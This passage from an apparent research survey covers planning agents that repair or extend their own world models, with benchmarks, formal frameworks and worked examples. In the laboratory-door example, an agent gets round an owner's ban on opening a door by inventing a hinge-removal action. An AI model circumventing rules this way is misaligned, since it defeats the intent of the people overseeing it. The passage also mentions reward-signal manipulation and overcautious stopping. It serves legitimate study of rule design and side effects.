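| GLM 5.2, domain only, high reasoning effort | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, domain and test plans, high reasoning effort | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The hitting-set algorithm is designed to pass every test, but its edits often differ from the corrections the author intended. When several repairs are equally small, it returns an arbitrary one, and the intended repair may not be among the smallest. The language models came much closer to the intended corrections but failed some of the tests. On Thoughtful, a solitaire card game, both language models in the table passed only 6%. Giving a model the test plans did not always help. At default reasoning effort, it lowered GLM 5.2's F₁ score from 0.85 to 0.78.

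With default effort and only the domain, the best model from 2025 scored 0.53, and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. Some of this improvement may come from memorization, since the domains are public and the language models may have been trained on them. Bavandpour and Bercher also left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. They recommend using a language model to rank the likely edits and a symbolic algorithm to make sure that the tests pass.

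### Revising the model while acting

Most of this work is meant for people who write planning models. They supply the test plans and reject implausible edits. An agent revising its model during a task has to collect its own evidence and may have nobody to ask.

In 2011, Weber and Bryce built a planner, DeFault, and an agent, Goalie, for models in which the designer has marked some preconditions and effects as merely possible. If there are n of these, the true model could be any of 2ⁿ versions, and DeFault works out in which of them a plan would fail. Suppose the robot has no key and can reach the store room through a front door that may require one or a side door that certainly doesn't. The plan through the front door fails in half of the versions, so DeFault prefers the side door when the two routes otherwise look equally good.

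Goalie learns as it carries out the plan. If the state changes, the action must have succeeded, so Goalie can rule out every possible precondition that did not hold. It also confirms or rules out possible effects by comparing the states before and after. An unchanged state is harder to interpret, because a failed pull at the door may point to a missing precondition or a wrong effect. If the designer has marked both as possible, Goalie stores both explanations in a logical formula and continues. It replans only when the formula implies that an earlier action failed or that the next one will.

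The simplest version of DeFault that considers possible failures found a more robust plan than a version that ignored them in 629 comparisons, and a less robust one in 155. But it solved only 1,075 problems, while the other version solved 1,751. During execution, its plans tended to need fewer actions and less replanning on longer tasks, though the version that ignored failures was often faster overall. Goalie also depends on the designer to list the right possibilities, and it cannot learn that the lock is a precondition unless someone has marked it as a possible one.

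Sarath Sreedharan and Michael Katz took a different approach in 2023, which Bercher and colleagues describe in their survey. The agent starts with an *optimistic* model, one that allows every plan that works in reality and probably many that don't. It generates a varied set of plans and tries them in a simulator. When a plan fails, the agent adds a precondition or removes an effect, keeping the model consistent with all the failures and successes so far. The agent needs no plan from a person, but it needs a simulator in which failures are harmless. An optimistic model has the advantage that if the planner finds no plan in it, none exists in reality either. Conservative action learning instead allows an action only where past observations guarantee that it will work. HYDRA, an agent for open worlds, also repairs numerical quantities in its model.

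### Keeping several repairs

In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (October 2026) tested an agent that keeps every repair compatible with its observations, rather than choosing one, and gives each a weight.

They simulated 24 devices with two stages, A and B. Each stage accepts some combinations of four on/off settings and rejects the others. The rule that decides this is in effect a precondition, and the agent's model of it is wrong. After six observations per stage, many repairs remain possible. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra proposed one for each stage, and 16 of its 48 proposals were completely correct. The agent puts half of the total weight on this proposal and spreads the other half evenly over all compatible repairs. For a combination of settings q, the probability that stage j accepts is

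pⱼ(q) = Σₕ wⱼ(h) · h(q)

where h(q) is 1 if repair h predicts acceptance and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ(h) is the weight of h. After each new observation, the agent discards the repairs that predicted it wrongly and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

For each job, the agent can choose among several routes, each consisting of a combination q_A for stage A and q_B for stage B. Trying a combination costs c(q), which is 1 plus a quarter for every setting that is on. If either stage rejects, the agent uses a backup that always works and costs b = 8. With P_A and P_B as the probabilities that the two stages accept their combinations, a route has the expected cost

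L = c(q_A) + P_A · c(q_B) + (1 − P_A · P_B) · b

The agent always runs the first stage, runs the second only if the first accepts, and uses the backup if either stage rejects. It chooses the route with the lowest cost, or goes straight to the backup if that costs less. It can also run a test beforehand if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the test.

In one recorded job, the agent could try combination 5 for stage A and combination 11 for stage B, at a total cost of 1.50 + 1.75 = 3.25 if both accepted. But it gave stage B only a 0.278 chance of accepting. The figures in the study imply a chance of about 0.97 for stage A, so the expected cost of the route was about 9.0 and the backup was the better choice. A test of stage B cost 1. If stage B accepted, the expected cost of the job would fall from 8 to 3.41, and if it rejected, the cost would stay at 8. The expected net gain was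 therefore

0.278 × (8 − 3.41) − 1 ≈ 0.276

The agent ran the test, stage B accepted, and the route succeeded, so the agent spent 4.25 in total. An agent that relied only on GPT-6-Astra's repair went straight to the backup and spent 8. But an agent that gave all compatible repairs equal weight tried a route without any test and spent only 3.25.

Over 1,536 separate jobs without tests, the mixture of repairs had a total cost of 9,029.75, which was 2.14% less than the 9,227.25 for using GPT-6-Astra's repair alone. The mixture had lower costs on eight devices, equal costs on seven and higher costs on nine. Tests costing 0.25 reduced the mixture's total to 8,322.50. Tests costing 1 saved almost nothing, and the agent ran none when they cost 4. It also ran none when Hwang and Won added costs for resetting the device and for running stage A to reach stage B.

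Such tests can still pay off if the agent uses the same device many times. Hwang and Won therefore had it do 64 jobs in a row on each device and learn from every attempt, with up to four tests per device at the full price:

| Weighting | Total cost without tests | Total cost with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Half on GPT-6-Astra's repair | 8,500.25 | 8,069.25 |
| Equal weights | 7,959.50 | 7,977.75 |

With half the weight on GPT-6-Astra's repair, tests reduced the total cost by 5.07%, although they raised the cost on 13 of the 24 devices. With equal weights, they raised the total slightly. Choosing tests instead by how much information they would give lowered the equal-weights total to 7,920.50, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

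The agent with equal weights and no tests did well because it tried more routes. It went straight to the backup on 571 jobs, compared with 741 for the agent that favoured GPT-6-Astra's repair, so it learned more from ordinary work. It refuted 30 of GPT-6-Astra's 32 wrong repairs, while the other agent refuted 16 without tests and 25 with them. An agent that trusts a model in which an action fails will avoid that action, so it never finds out that the model is wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly concludes that pulling never opens the store-room door will stop pulling it.

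## Defining problems that lie outside the agent's model, 2010 to 2022

The agent in Hwang and Won's experiment knew every action it could take and was unsure only about the results. A robot that has never turned a key, by contrast, has no reason in its model to pick one up. From 2010 on, several researchers tried to define this situation precisely enough to prove something about it or to build an agent for it.

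### An action for discovering actions

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) extended it to agents that do not know all their actions but realize there may be more. They first published this framework in 2010.

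The agent has one special action, "explore", which doesn't change the state but may reveal a new action. Halpern and colleagues do not specify what exploring consists of. For a chess player it is thinking, and for a robot it could be trying out movements. They point out that most humanoid robots have more than 20 degrees of freedom, so the space of potential movements is huge, but only a few are useful.

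D(j, t) expresses how hard it is to find an undiscovered action. It is the probability that the t-th try succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier tries have failed. D rises with t for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because each failed try leaves less of the surface to search. It stays constant if the agent picks movements at random, and it falls for a mathematician who gets discouraged while looking for a proof.

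Halpern and colleagues ask when an agent can learn, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, to collect an average reward close to the best possible one. If the undiscovered actions could be better than the known ones and no single try is certain to succeed, the answer depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … Their algorithm URMAX learns near-optimal behaviour if this sum is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee such behaviour if it is finite.

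Their example has a single state and two actions. The agent knows the first, which pays r₁. It also knows that there is a second, which pays more, r₂, but not what that action is. Each try at finding it succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)², so 1/4 for the first, 1/9 for the second, and so on. The probability that t tries all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This is 3/4 after one try and 2/3 after two, but it never falls to 1/2. However long the agent searches, it is more likely to miss the better action than to find it, and its expected average reward is at most (r₁ + r₂)/2. Each try removes a fraction of the remaining risk of failure, and these fractions shrink so quickly that all of them together remove only half. The first row of this table is their example, and the other two are added for comparison:

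| D(1, t) | Sum over all tries | Probability that 100 tries fail | Limit of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | about 0.645 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.1 | infinite | 0.00003 | 0 |

Learning time depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, URMAX needs polynomial time. A random search through a finite set of movements meets this condition because D is constant. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter. But the constant can be tiny. If a robot has 20 joints with ten positions each, and only one posture is useful, a random try finds it with probability 10⁻²⁰. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the framework to continuous movements and also analyses more guided exploration. Where the chance of discovery is too low, Halpern and colleagues recommend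 having engineers program the actions.

URMAX stops exploring a state after K₀ tries, where K₀ is the smallest number for which the sum of D(1, t) over those tries reaches ln(4N/δ). Here N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the risk of failure that the designer accepts. With ten states and a risk of 5%, the sum has to reach about 6.68. That takes 67 tries if D is always 0.1 and about 1,220 if it is 1/(t + 1). If N is unknown, URMAX runs repeatedly with larger guesses, so K₀ keeps growing and the agent never permanently stops exploring.

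The rule also requires the agent to know D. A designer can calculate D for a random search through a known set of movements, but a robot whose model does not include keys has no obvious way to get it.

### MacGyver problems

Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University approached these problems through classical planning. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) proposed testing machines by giving them a problem they cannot solve with what they know and watching what they do. The test is named after the 1980s television series *MacGyver*, whose hero escapes from danger with paper clips and rubber bands. *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) developed the idea further.

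They define three planning domains, each inside the one before:

- The *universe* contains everything that any agent could perceive or do.
- The *world* of an agent is the part of the universe that its sensors and body give it access to.
- The *agent subdomain* is the part of its world that the agent knows about at the moment.

In a MacGyver problem, the agent could reach the goal in its world but not in its subdomain. If Γ_W(s₀) and Γ_Σ(s₀) are the sets of states reachable from the initial state s₀ in the world and in the subdomain, then some state in Γ_W(s₀) contains the goal g and no state in Γ_Σ(s₀) does. The formula in both papers is stricter than their explanation, because it requires g to hold in *every* state that is reachable only in the world. The locked store room is a MacGyver problem for a robot that has a gripper but no operator for turning keys, though not for a robot vacuum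 cleaner, which has no arm. SPOTTER, the system for inventing operators, later applied this idea to reinforcement learning.

To solve such a problem, the agent needs a *domain extension*, which adds states, actions or transitions from its world to its subdomain. It can get one by observing, taking advice or examining its own abilities. An *insightful strategy* is a plan together with a set of such changes that make the goal reachable in the enlarged subdomain. The agent then has an ordinary planning problem, which may still be hard. The definition covers both a single flash of insight and a long series of small changes, and it does not depend on any particular algorithm.

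The agent's subdomain is part of the world in this framework, so the agent's knowledge can be incomplete but never false. The framework therefore cannot represent a robot whose model contains a transition that the world does not, such as a locked door opening when pulled. Sarathy and Scheutz mention domain contractions, which could remove such a transition, but define only extensions.

They prove two theorems about whether a given planning problem is a MacGyver problem. First, the question is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always answer it. The algorithm can search the whole subdomain and the whole world because both have finitely many states. Second, the question is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest questions that a computer can answer with memory exponential in the size of the input. Ordinary planning is equally hard when operators contain variables, because a short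 description can then stand for exponentially many facts.

The 2018 paper omits the proofs as straightforward, but the 2017 paper includes them. To show that the question is at least as hard as planning, Sarathy and Scheutz take any planning problem and use its domain as the agent's subdomain. They then construct the world by adding one state that satisfies the goal and an action that reaches it from every state. The goal is now always reachable in the world, so this is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original problem has no plan. Sarathy and Scheutz mistakenly write that the original problem must have a plan. The theorem still holds, because an algorithm that can answer a yes-or-no question within exponential memory can also answer the opposite question.

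Sarathy and Scheutz conclude that an agent needs heuristics, and that no single heuristic will work for all MacGyver problems. This is right, but a more basic reason for it than the theorem is that the algorithm needs a description of the agent's world as input, and the agent doesn't have one. Unlimited computing power would not change that. The theorem is a weaker reason because planning is just as hard in the worst case, yet planners solve many problems in practice.

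### Moving a block without touching it

Cup World, the example in the 2018 paper, contains a block, a cup and three locations on a table. The robot has one operator, pick-and-place, made up of six smaller actions: reach for, grasp, lift, move over, set down and release. Moving the block from L1 to L3 takes a single step. The task becomes a MacGyver problem when the gripper is not allowed to touch the block.

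Sarathy and Scheutz describe how an agent might solve it:

1. It breaks pick-and-place into its six parts and plans again. This fails, because grasping the block means touching it.
2. It tries an easier problem, which is to move the block without lifting it. It drops the precondition that it must be holding an object in order to move it across the table, and so obtains a new action, *nudge*. When it tries this on the cup, the cup slides.
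3. It relaxes other preconditions. Setting something down normally requires a clear location, but the agent turns the cup over and puts it down on top of the block. The block disappears from view.
4. To explain this, it invents a predicate P that relates the block, the cup and the location, and an action *cover* that makes P true. A person may later help it to rename the predicate *enclosed*.
5. By experimenting, it learns *scoot*, a version of nudge in which the block moves along with the cup that encloses it.

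Sarathy and Scheutz describe the two new actions in words. As operators, they could look like this:

```
cover(cup, block, L1)
  must hold:  holding(cup), at(block, L1)
  adds:       enclosed(block, cup), at(cup, L1)
  deletes:    holding(cup)

scoot(cup, block, L1, L3)
  must hold:  enclosed(block, cup), at(cup, L1), at(block, L1)
  adds:       at(cup, L3), at(block, L3)
  deletes:    at(cup, L1), at(block, L1)
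```

The agent can now plan to pick up the cup, cover the block and scoot both to L3. Nudge required only a change to an old action, whereas cover and scoot depend on a predicate the model lacked. The third step is also ambiguous, since a block that vanishes under a cup could be hidden or gone. The agent can find out only through a further experiment, such as lifting the cup again.

No program produced this solution, and Sarathy and Scheutz already knew it when they chose the heuristics. They call it a blueprint and write that nobody had yet demonstrated a general solution to a MacGyver problem. An agent that drops preconditions without knowing the answer will also create many useless actions, and the blueprint has no rule for which actions to try first.

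### Conceptual spaces

Sarathy and Scheutz took the idea of widening the agent's own framework from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity looks for new possibilities within a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking that has its own rules, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. For example, Kekulé opened up a new area of chemistry when he dropped the assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms and proposed that benzene was a ring.

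*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) puts this into mathematical form. It starts from a universe U of all possible concepts. A set of rules R determines which of them belong to the conceptual space C, a second set T describes how a particular creator searches, and a third set E determines which results are valuable. Changing R or T is then itself a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that a real difference remains, because exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged. But she concedes that the boundary is not clear-cut, since even a trivial rule change makes something possible that wasn't before.

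Distinguishing R from T is useful for planning. The predicates and operators of a planning domain correspond roughly to R, the planner's search method to T, and the goal to E. Wiggins uses the term conceptual uninspiration for cases where C contains nothing of value, and generative uninspiration for cases where C contains something of value but the search fails to find it. A MacGyver problem involves conceptual uninspiration, so the agent must change its model. An agent facing generative uninspiration needs only a better search. If the planner runs out of time, the agent can't tell which of the two it faces.

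Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) built their survey of the field, *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, around these ideas. They object that the definition of MacGyver problems leaves out learning and does not describe how an agent might change its knowledge. In their framework, a concept is any state or action, and the agent starts with a conceptual space C that contains only some of the concepts it could have. Creative problem solving is the process by which an agent that cannot reach its goal with C manipulates C to obtain a new space C′ = f(C), which adds concepts that make the goal achievable.

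Their example is a robot in a room of nine squares that can move around and push a box onto empty squares. It has to leave with the lights off, but they stay off only while something presses a switch on the floor. The robot must discover that it can push the box onto the switch. Gizzi and colleagues describe three kinds of f:

| Method | What the agent does | In the room with the switch |
|---|---|---|
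| Exploratory | Searches the universal set, guided by a reward or heuristic | Pushes the box around until it lands on the switch |
| Combinational | Combines concepts it already has | Considers the box and switch as one object |
| Transformational | Represents all its concepts in a new way | Describes actions by their forces and notices that the box would press down |

The names come from Boden, but she uses "exploratory" for exploration within the conceptual space, while here it means exploration that leads outside it. The definition also seems to cover any reinforcement learner that finds a useful new action by ordinary trial and error. Gizzi and colleagues therefore add a novelty requirement, which rules out using a plastic food box to store food but allows using it as a soap dish. They acknowledge that they judge novelty subjectively.

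### When to stop searching

Both definitions take the viewpoint of a researcher who knows the agent's world and can say whether a problem is a MacGyver problem and whether an extension solved it. The agent knows only that it has found no plan, which would also be true if the goal were impossible, so neither definition helps it decide whether to keep searching. Even a guarantee that a solution exists would not be enough, since the agent in Halpern and colleagues' example has one and may still search forever.

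The universal set is no easier to search, because an agent cannot go through concepts it does not have. Designers have to supply a way to generate candidates. In one system in the survey, for example, a robot varies a numerical setting of a known action over a fixed range. Wiggins had met a similar difficulty. He wanted to improve the search by using a valuable concept it had missed as a guide, but he saw no clear way to pick one automatically, "except at random or by use of an oracle".

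Sarathy and Scheutz (2022), in *BIPLEX*, argue that the missing information has to come from the environment, so an agent should plan experiments as part of its search. They criticize the 2020 version of Gizzi and colleagues' framework because its three methods involve no experiments. The objection is weaker against the 2022 survey, which counts learning by trial in the environment as exploratory.

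BIPLEX is a program that works in a simulated kitchen and describes each object by its properties. Egg yolk, for example, is yellow, fatty and liquid. If there is no yolk and no action that makes any, the planner fails and a routine called PLAY takes over:

1. It selects the available ingredients that share at least one property with yolk.
2. It forms every combination of them and keeps those that have all the required properties between them.
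3. It plans how to mix the first combination and carries out the plan.
4. If a new substance with all the required properties appears, it stops. Otherwise it tries the next combination.

Suppose BIPLEX needs a substitute that is yellow, fatty and liquid, and the kitchen contains milk, water, yogurt and applesauce. Only the applesauce is yellow. It is also fatty but not listed as liquid, while the other three are. Every suitable combination must therefore include applesauce and at least one other ingredient, which leaves seven of the 16 possible subsets. In the run that Sarathy and Scheutz report, there were 79 combinations. BIPLEX first tried yogurt with oil, which produced nothing. It then tried yogurt with applesauce, which produced an eggless batter with all three properties, and accepted it as a substitute.

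Gil's EXPO had already planned experiments to find missing preconditions, whereas BIPLEX experiments to create types of object that its model did not contain. Sarathy and Scheutz implemented BIPLEX but present only worked examples, not a systematic comparison with other planners. When a mixture fails, the program does not learn which others are likely to fail. It may also accept a substitute that proves useless in a later step, and it cannot yet go back and try another. Sarathy and Scheutz add that cost, a lack of materials or ethical limits may rule out an experiment, and suggest that a person could decide in such cases.

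PLAY does give the agent a stopping point, because the list of combinations is finite and BIPLEX gives up when it has tried them all. But the list contains only combinations suggested by the properties the designers chose. For example, salt melts ice into water, but if BIPLEX needed a clear liquid and had both ingredients, it would give up without combining them, because it describes both as solid and neither as clear.

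## Keeping plans, goals and rules sound when the model changes, 2011 onwards

BIPLEX may accept a substitute that later proves useless, but a robot that acts on such a guess can do more damage. Its plan may fail if an operator it has just learned is wrong. Its goal may use terms that the revised model no longer contains, and rules that people wrote for the old model may not cover what the robot can do with the revised one.

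### Acting only on what has always worked

EXPO learned missing preconditions from failed actions, which is no use where a single failure would do too much harm. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body and probably cannot replan there. Their agent is not allowed to experiment. It starts with no operators and has only records of successful plans, for instance from when a person controlled the machine.

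For each use of an action a, the records contain the state s before it and the state s′ after it. A state gives every property a value, so "unlocked" appears in it as explicitly as "locked" would. Taken over all recorded uses of a, the states limit what the true operator can be:

pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ ∖ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

As in OBSERVER, a fact that was absent even once when the action worked cannot be a precondition. Every observed change must be an effect, and every effect must hold after each use. Within these limits, the method chooses the most preconditions and the fewest effects. Suppose the records show a robot opening a door twice:

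| Property | Before the first use | Before the second use | Learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | shut | shut | shut |
| Lock | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| Gripper | empty | empty | empty |
| Light | on | off | none |

Both times the door was open afterwards and nothing else had changed, so the only effect the robot learns is that the door is open. It will now avoid pulling at locked doors, although it has never pulled at one. But it also won't open a door while carrying a parcel, even if it could push the handle down with its elbow.

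The reason for this refusal is that opening a door might make the robot drop whatever it is holding. The records cannot show such an effect because the gripper was empty both times. The learned operator omits the effect, which is harmless because the operator applies only when the gripper is already empty. The safety proof uses the same argument. If an action makes a fact true but the records never show the change, the fact was true before every recorded use of the action. The fact is therefore a learned precondition, and the prediction is still correct.

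Stern and Juba prove that whenever the learned model allows an action, the true model allows it too and predicts the same next state. Every plan found with the learned model therefore works. The proof relies on the usual assumptions of classical planning, such as deterministic actions and full observation of the state. A robot whose states omit the lock does not meet these assumptions, and from the same two successes it would conclude that any shut door opens when its gripper is empty.

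The price is that the planner rejects plans that would have worked. According to Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, no model that the same records can prove safe allows more plans than this one. A better algorithm therefore could not avoid the refusals without giving up the guarantee. More records can, and Stern and Juba calculate how many successful plans are enough:

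m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of properties, and d the largest number of values a property can have. With probability 1 − δ, the planner then solves all but a fraction ε of the solvable problems. With five actions, ten yes-or-no properties, and ε and δ both set to 5%, the bound is 2,446 plans. Safety requires no minimum number of plans, because without any records the model contains no actions and the agent does nothing.

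The formula also helps to interpret a failed search. If a fraction μ of all problems is solvable, the probability that a problem has a solution although the planner found none is at most

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.045 / 0.145, or about 31%. So a planner that solves 95% of solvable problems can still be wrong in nearly a third of the cases where it finds no plan.

The 2017 method has to learn about each door separately. Juba and colleagues learn one operator for all doors, assuming that its preconditions concern only the objects the action involves. The number of records needed therefore no longer depends on the number of objects. For a small delivery domain with trucks and packages, their bound is 324 plans when ε and δ are both 5%. But in tests on twelve domains, the algorithm recovered the true model every time from at most two plans.

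Later work extends the method to richer models. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) covers quantities such as fuel. Its first algorithm cannot use an action that involves n quantities until it has n + 1 independent observations, while an improved version needs only one observation. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects that occur only under certain conditions. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses failures as well as successes and learns an optimistic model alongside the cautious one, so the agent can sometimes tell that no plan exists. *SkillWrapper* (2025) defines similar guarantees for models whose predicates the robot invented.

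Safe learning depends on someone having performed the action before, and its bounds assume that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. Neither condition holds in a MacGyver problem. If nobody has recorded a key being turned, the safe model will not contain unlock(door), so the robot must take an action it cannot prove safe to get into the store room.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Adding a predicate usually leaves a goal such as in(store) intact, because the goal is still either true or false in every state. Replacing a predicate that the goal uses may break the goal. If the robot discovers that the store room is really two rooms and replaces in(store) with in(front) and in(back), it has to decide whether either room satisfies the original goal.

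If an agent changes its ontology, meaning its model of its environment, a goal defined in terms of the old model may no longer make sense. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects. The agent could avoid the problem by pursuing a reward signal from its sensors, but de Blanc rejects this because people care about the outside world and the agent might manipulate the signal.

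He represents the goal as a utility function U₀, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. For the new model, the agent needs a map φ, where φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The new utility of s is then the average

U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)

To find φ, the method also uses a map ψ from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give the same result as the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should produce the same sensor readings. The method chooses the two maps that minimize

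Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The matrices Tˣ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and the matrices A contain the probabilities of sensor readings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, summed over the columns. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which would make the matrix dimensions incompatible. A program starts from random maps and improves them in small steps.

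His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to have four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The first two rows below come from the best of ten runs. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old third cell:

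| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is the old third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected. With the other goal, the agent would go to the new fourth cell. This is right if the designer wanted the agent next to the right end, but wrong if the designer chose the third cell because it is two steps from the left end. The old model does not record the designer's reason, so the method cannot take it into account.

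De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. For example, he gives errors in predicted states and in sensor readings the same weight, and another weighting could produce a different map. The program also found several local optima, maps that no small change could improve. The method takes too much computation for large models and requires both models to have the same actions and sensors. If the actions are operators, the method does not apply to an agent that has just invented one.

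Asking a person avoids some of this guesswork. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), when an agent infers that its reward depends on more variables than it knew, it asks an expert to name one. The expert's answer is true but may be incomplete. It may leave out, for instance, that the agent should also avoid outbreaks of fungus, so the agent may have to ask again later.

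### A rule about a door

Suppose a robot has to fetch a sample from a laboratory, but its owner has forbidden it to perform open(lab_door), because germs could spread through the building. The simplest way to enforce the rule is to remove this action from the planner's choices. The planner then finds no plan, and to the agent this looks like any other impasse. If it responds by searching for new actions, it treats the prohibition as a gap in its model. Suppose it discovers that it can take the door off:

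```
remove_hinges(lab_door)
  must hold:  in(hall), holding(screwdriver)
  adds:       removed(lab_door)

enter_gap(lab)
  must hold:  in(hall), removed(lab_door)
  adds:       in(lab)
  deletes:    in(hall)
```

The new plan is to remove the hinges and walk in. It never uses open(lab_door), so it complies with the rule. The owner could not have named remove_hinges, because the model had no such action when the owner wrote the rule.

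A rule about states covers more. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study planning with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, and have the planner learn during the search which states inevitably lead to it. If the condition is in(lab), it rules out entry through the door, a window or a ventilation shaft, whatever the actions are called. But the owner has to choose the right condition:

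| Rule | Open the door and enter | Remove the hinges and enter | Remove the hinges and pull the sample out with a hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform open(lab_door) | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| isopen(lab_door) must stay false | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| in(lab) must stay false | blocked | blocked | allowed |

The second rule fails because the agent records a missing door as removed, not as open. The third fails because germs can escape without the robot going in. The owner really wants contaminated(hall) to stay false, but cannot write this rule if the model has no predicate for contamination. Even with that predicate, the rule works only if the effects of remove_hinges include contamination, but the agent wrote those effects from what its sensors could detect.

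Rules also may not cover newly discovered objects. The method in *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) builds rules about the order of events into a robot's planning problem. The search can keep adding grasps and paths, but every object a rule names must be in the problem before the search starts. A rule about the laboratory door therefore doesn't automatically apply to a hatch the robot finds later.

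The agent could instead check each new capability before adding it to its model. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that a search can determine whether an agent can acquire a given capability step by step without ever making a forbidden one reachable. At the laboratory, such a check could reject remove_hinges because it makes in(lab) reachable. But the search needs lists of the possible and forbidden capabilities, and lists written in the old vocabulary would not include contamination.

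### Harm that the model leaves out

Another approach is to have the agent change as little as possible, so that nobody has to list every harm. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, treats this as a planning problem with costs. It defines a side effect as a changed fact that is not part of the goal. The robot would then leave the door on its hinges if it had another way to get the sample. But the definition compares only the states before and after the plan, so if the robot takes the door off and puts it back, removing the door does not count as a side effect, even though the germs have escaped.

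A plan can have side effects that harm others. In one example, a truck leaks oil that blocks the way of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that considers which goals the animals can still reach has the truck clean up some of the oil. It can do this because its model contains facts about oil. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, warn that a model may lack the vocabulary to represent a side effect. But they add that learned models with large vocabularies may represent side effects that the person who set the goal never thought of.

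Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested an agent that has no prior knowledge of the harm it causes. Its task is to push a box across a room as fast as possible, and it dirties a rug on the way. The agent proceeds in three steps:

1. It collects feedback on its actions. For example, a person approves or rejects an action, corrects it, or demonstrates the task.
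2. It trains a model that predicts the penalty for each action in each state.
3. It plans again to keep the penalty low, but may fall short of its best performance on the task only by a fixed amount, the *slack*.

The smallest slack that avoids all damage is the difference between the best result with all actions allowed and the best result without the harmful ones. If the direct route takes 20 steps and the shortest way around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3.

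In simulated rooms of 15 by 15 squares, the penalty was 10 for pushing the box over one surface and 5 for pushing it over another. Corrections reduced the damage with the fewest samples, and strict approval reduced it greatly with 500. The slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the approach by choosing the kind of feedback the agent would learn most from.

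When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the agent's states, the agent learned less well from feedback. It received a penalty for pushing the box on the rug but not on the bare floor, and it could not tell the two situations apart. At best it could learn an average penalty for pushing, which gave it no reason to go around the rug. Expanding the model with a predicate for the surface would make the agent safer here, because it could then use the feedback.

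They also tried changing the room. A simulated designer watched the robot's routes and chose among 24 modifications, such as covering the rug with a sheet or moving a vase. After observing at most five runs, the designer found a change that avoided the damage without altering the robot's behaviour. Learning from 500 feedback signals failed in the same setting. But the designer has to recognize the harm and predict what the robot will do. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider such changes unsuitable for an agent whose model or policy changes often.

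### When refusing to act does harm

An agent can avoid most side effects by doing very little. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a method that forbids the agent from changing any feature unless it is sure the change is acceptable. If this leaves no way to do the task, the agent asks a person which features it may change. In a later version, the agent stops working if side effects are unavoidable. The survey also mentions self-driving cars in Boston that would not run into obstacles and so stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. The cars did not know that they could edge forward to startle the birds. Engineers later fixed the problem by adding this knowledge, which extended what the cars could do.

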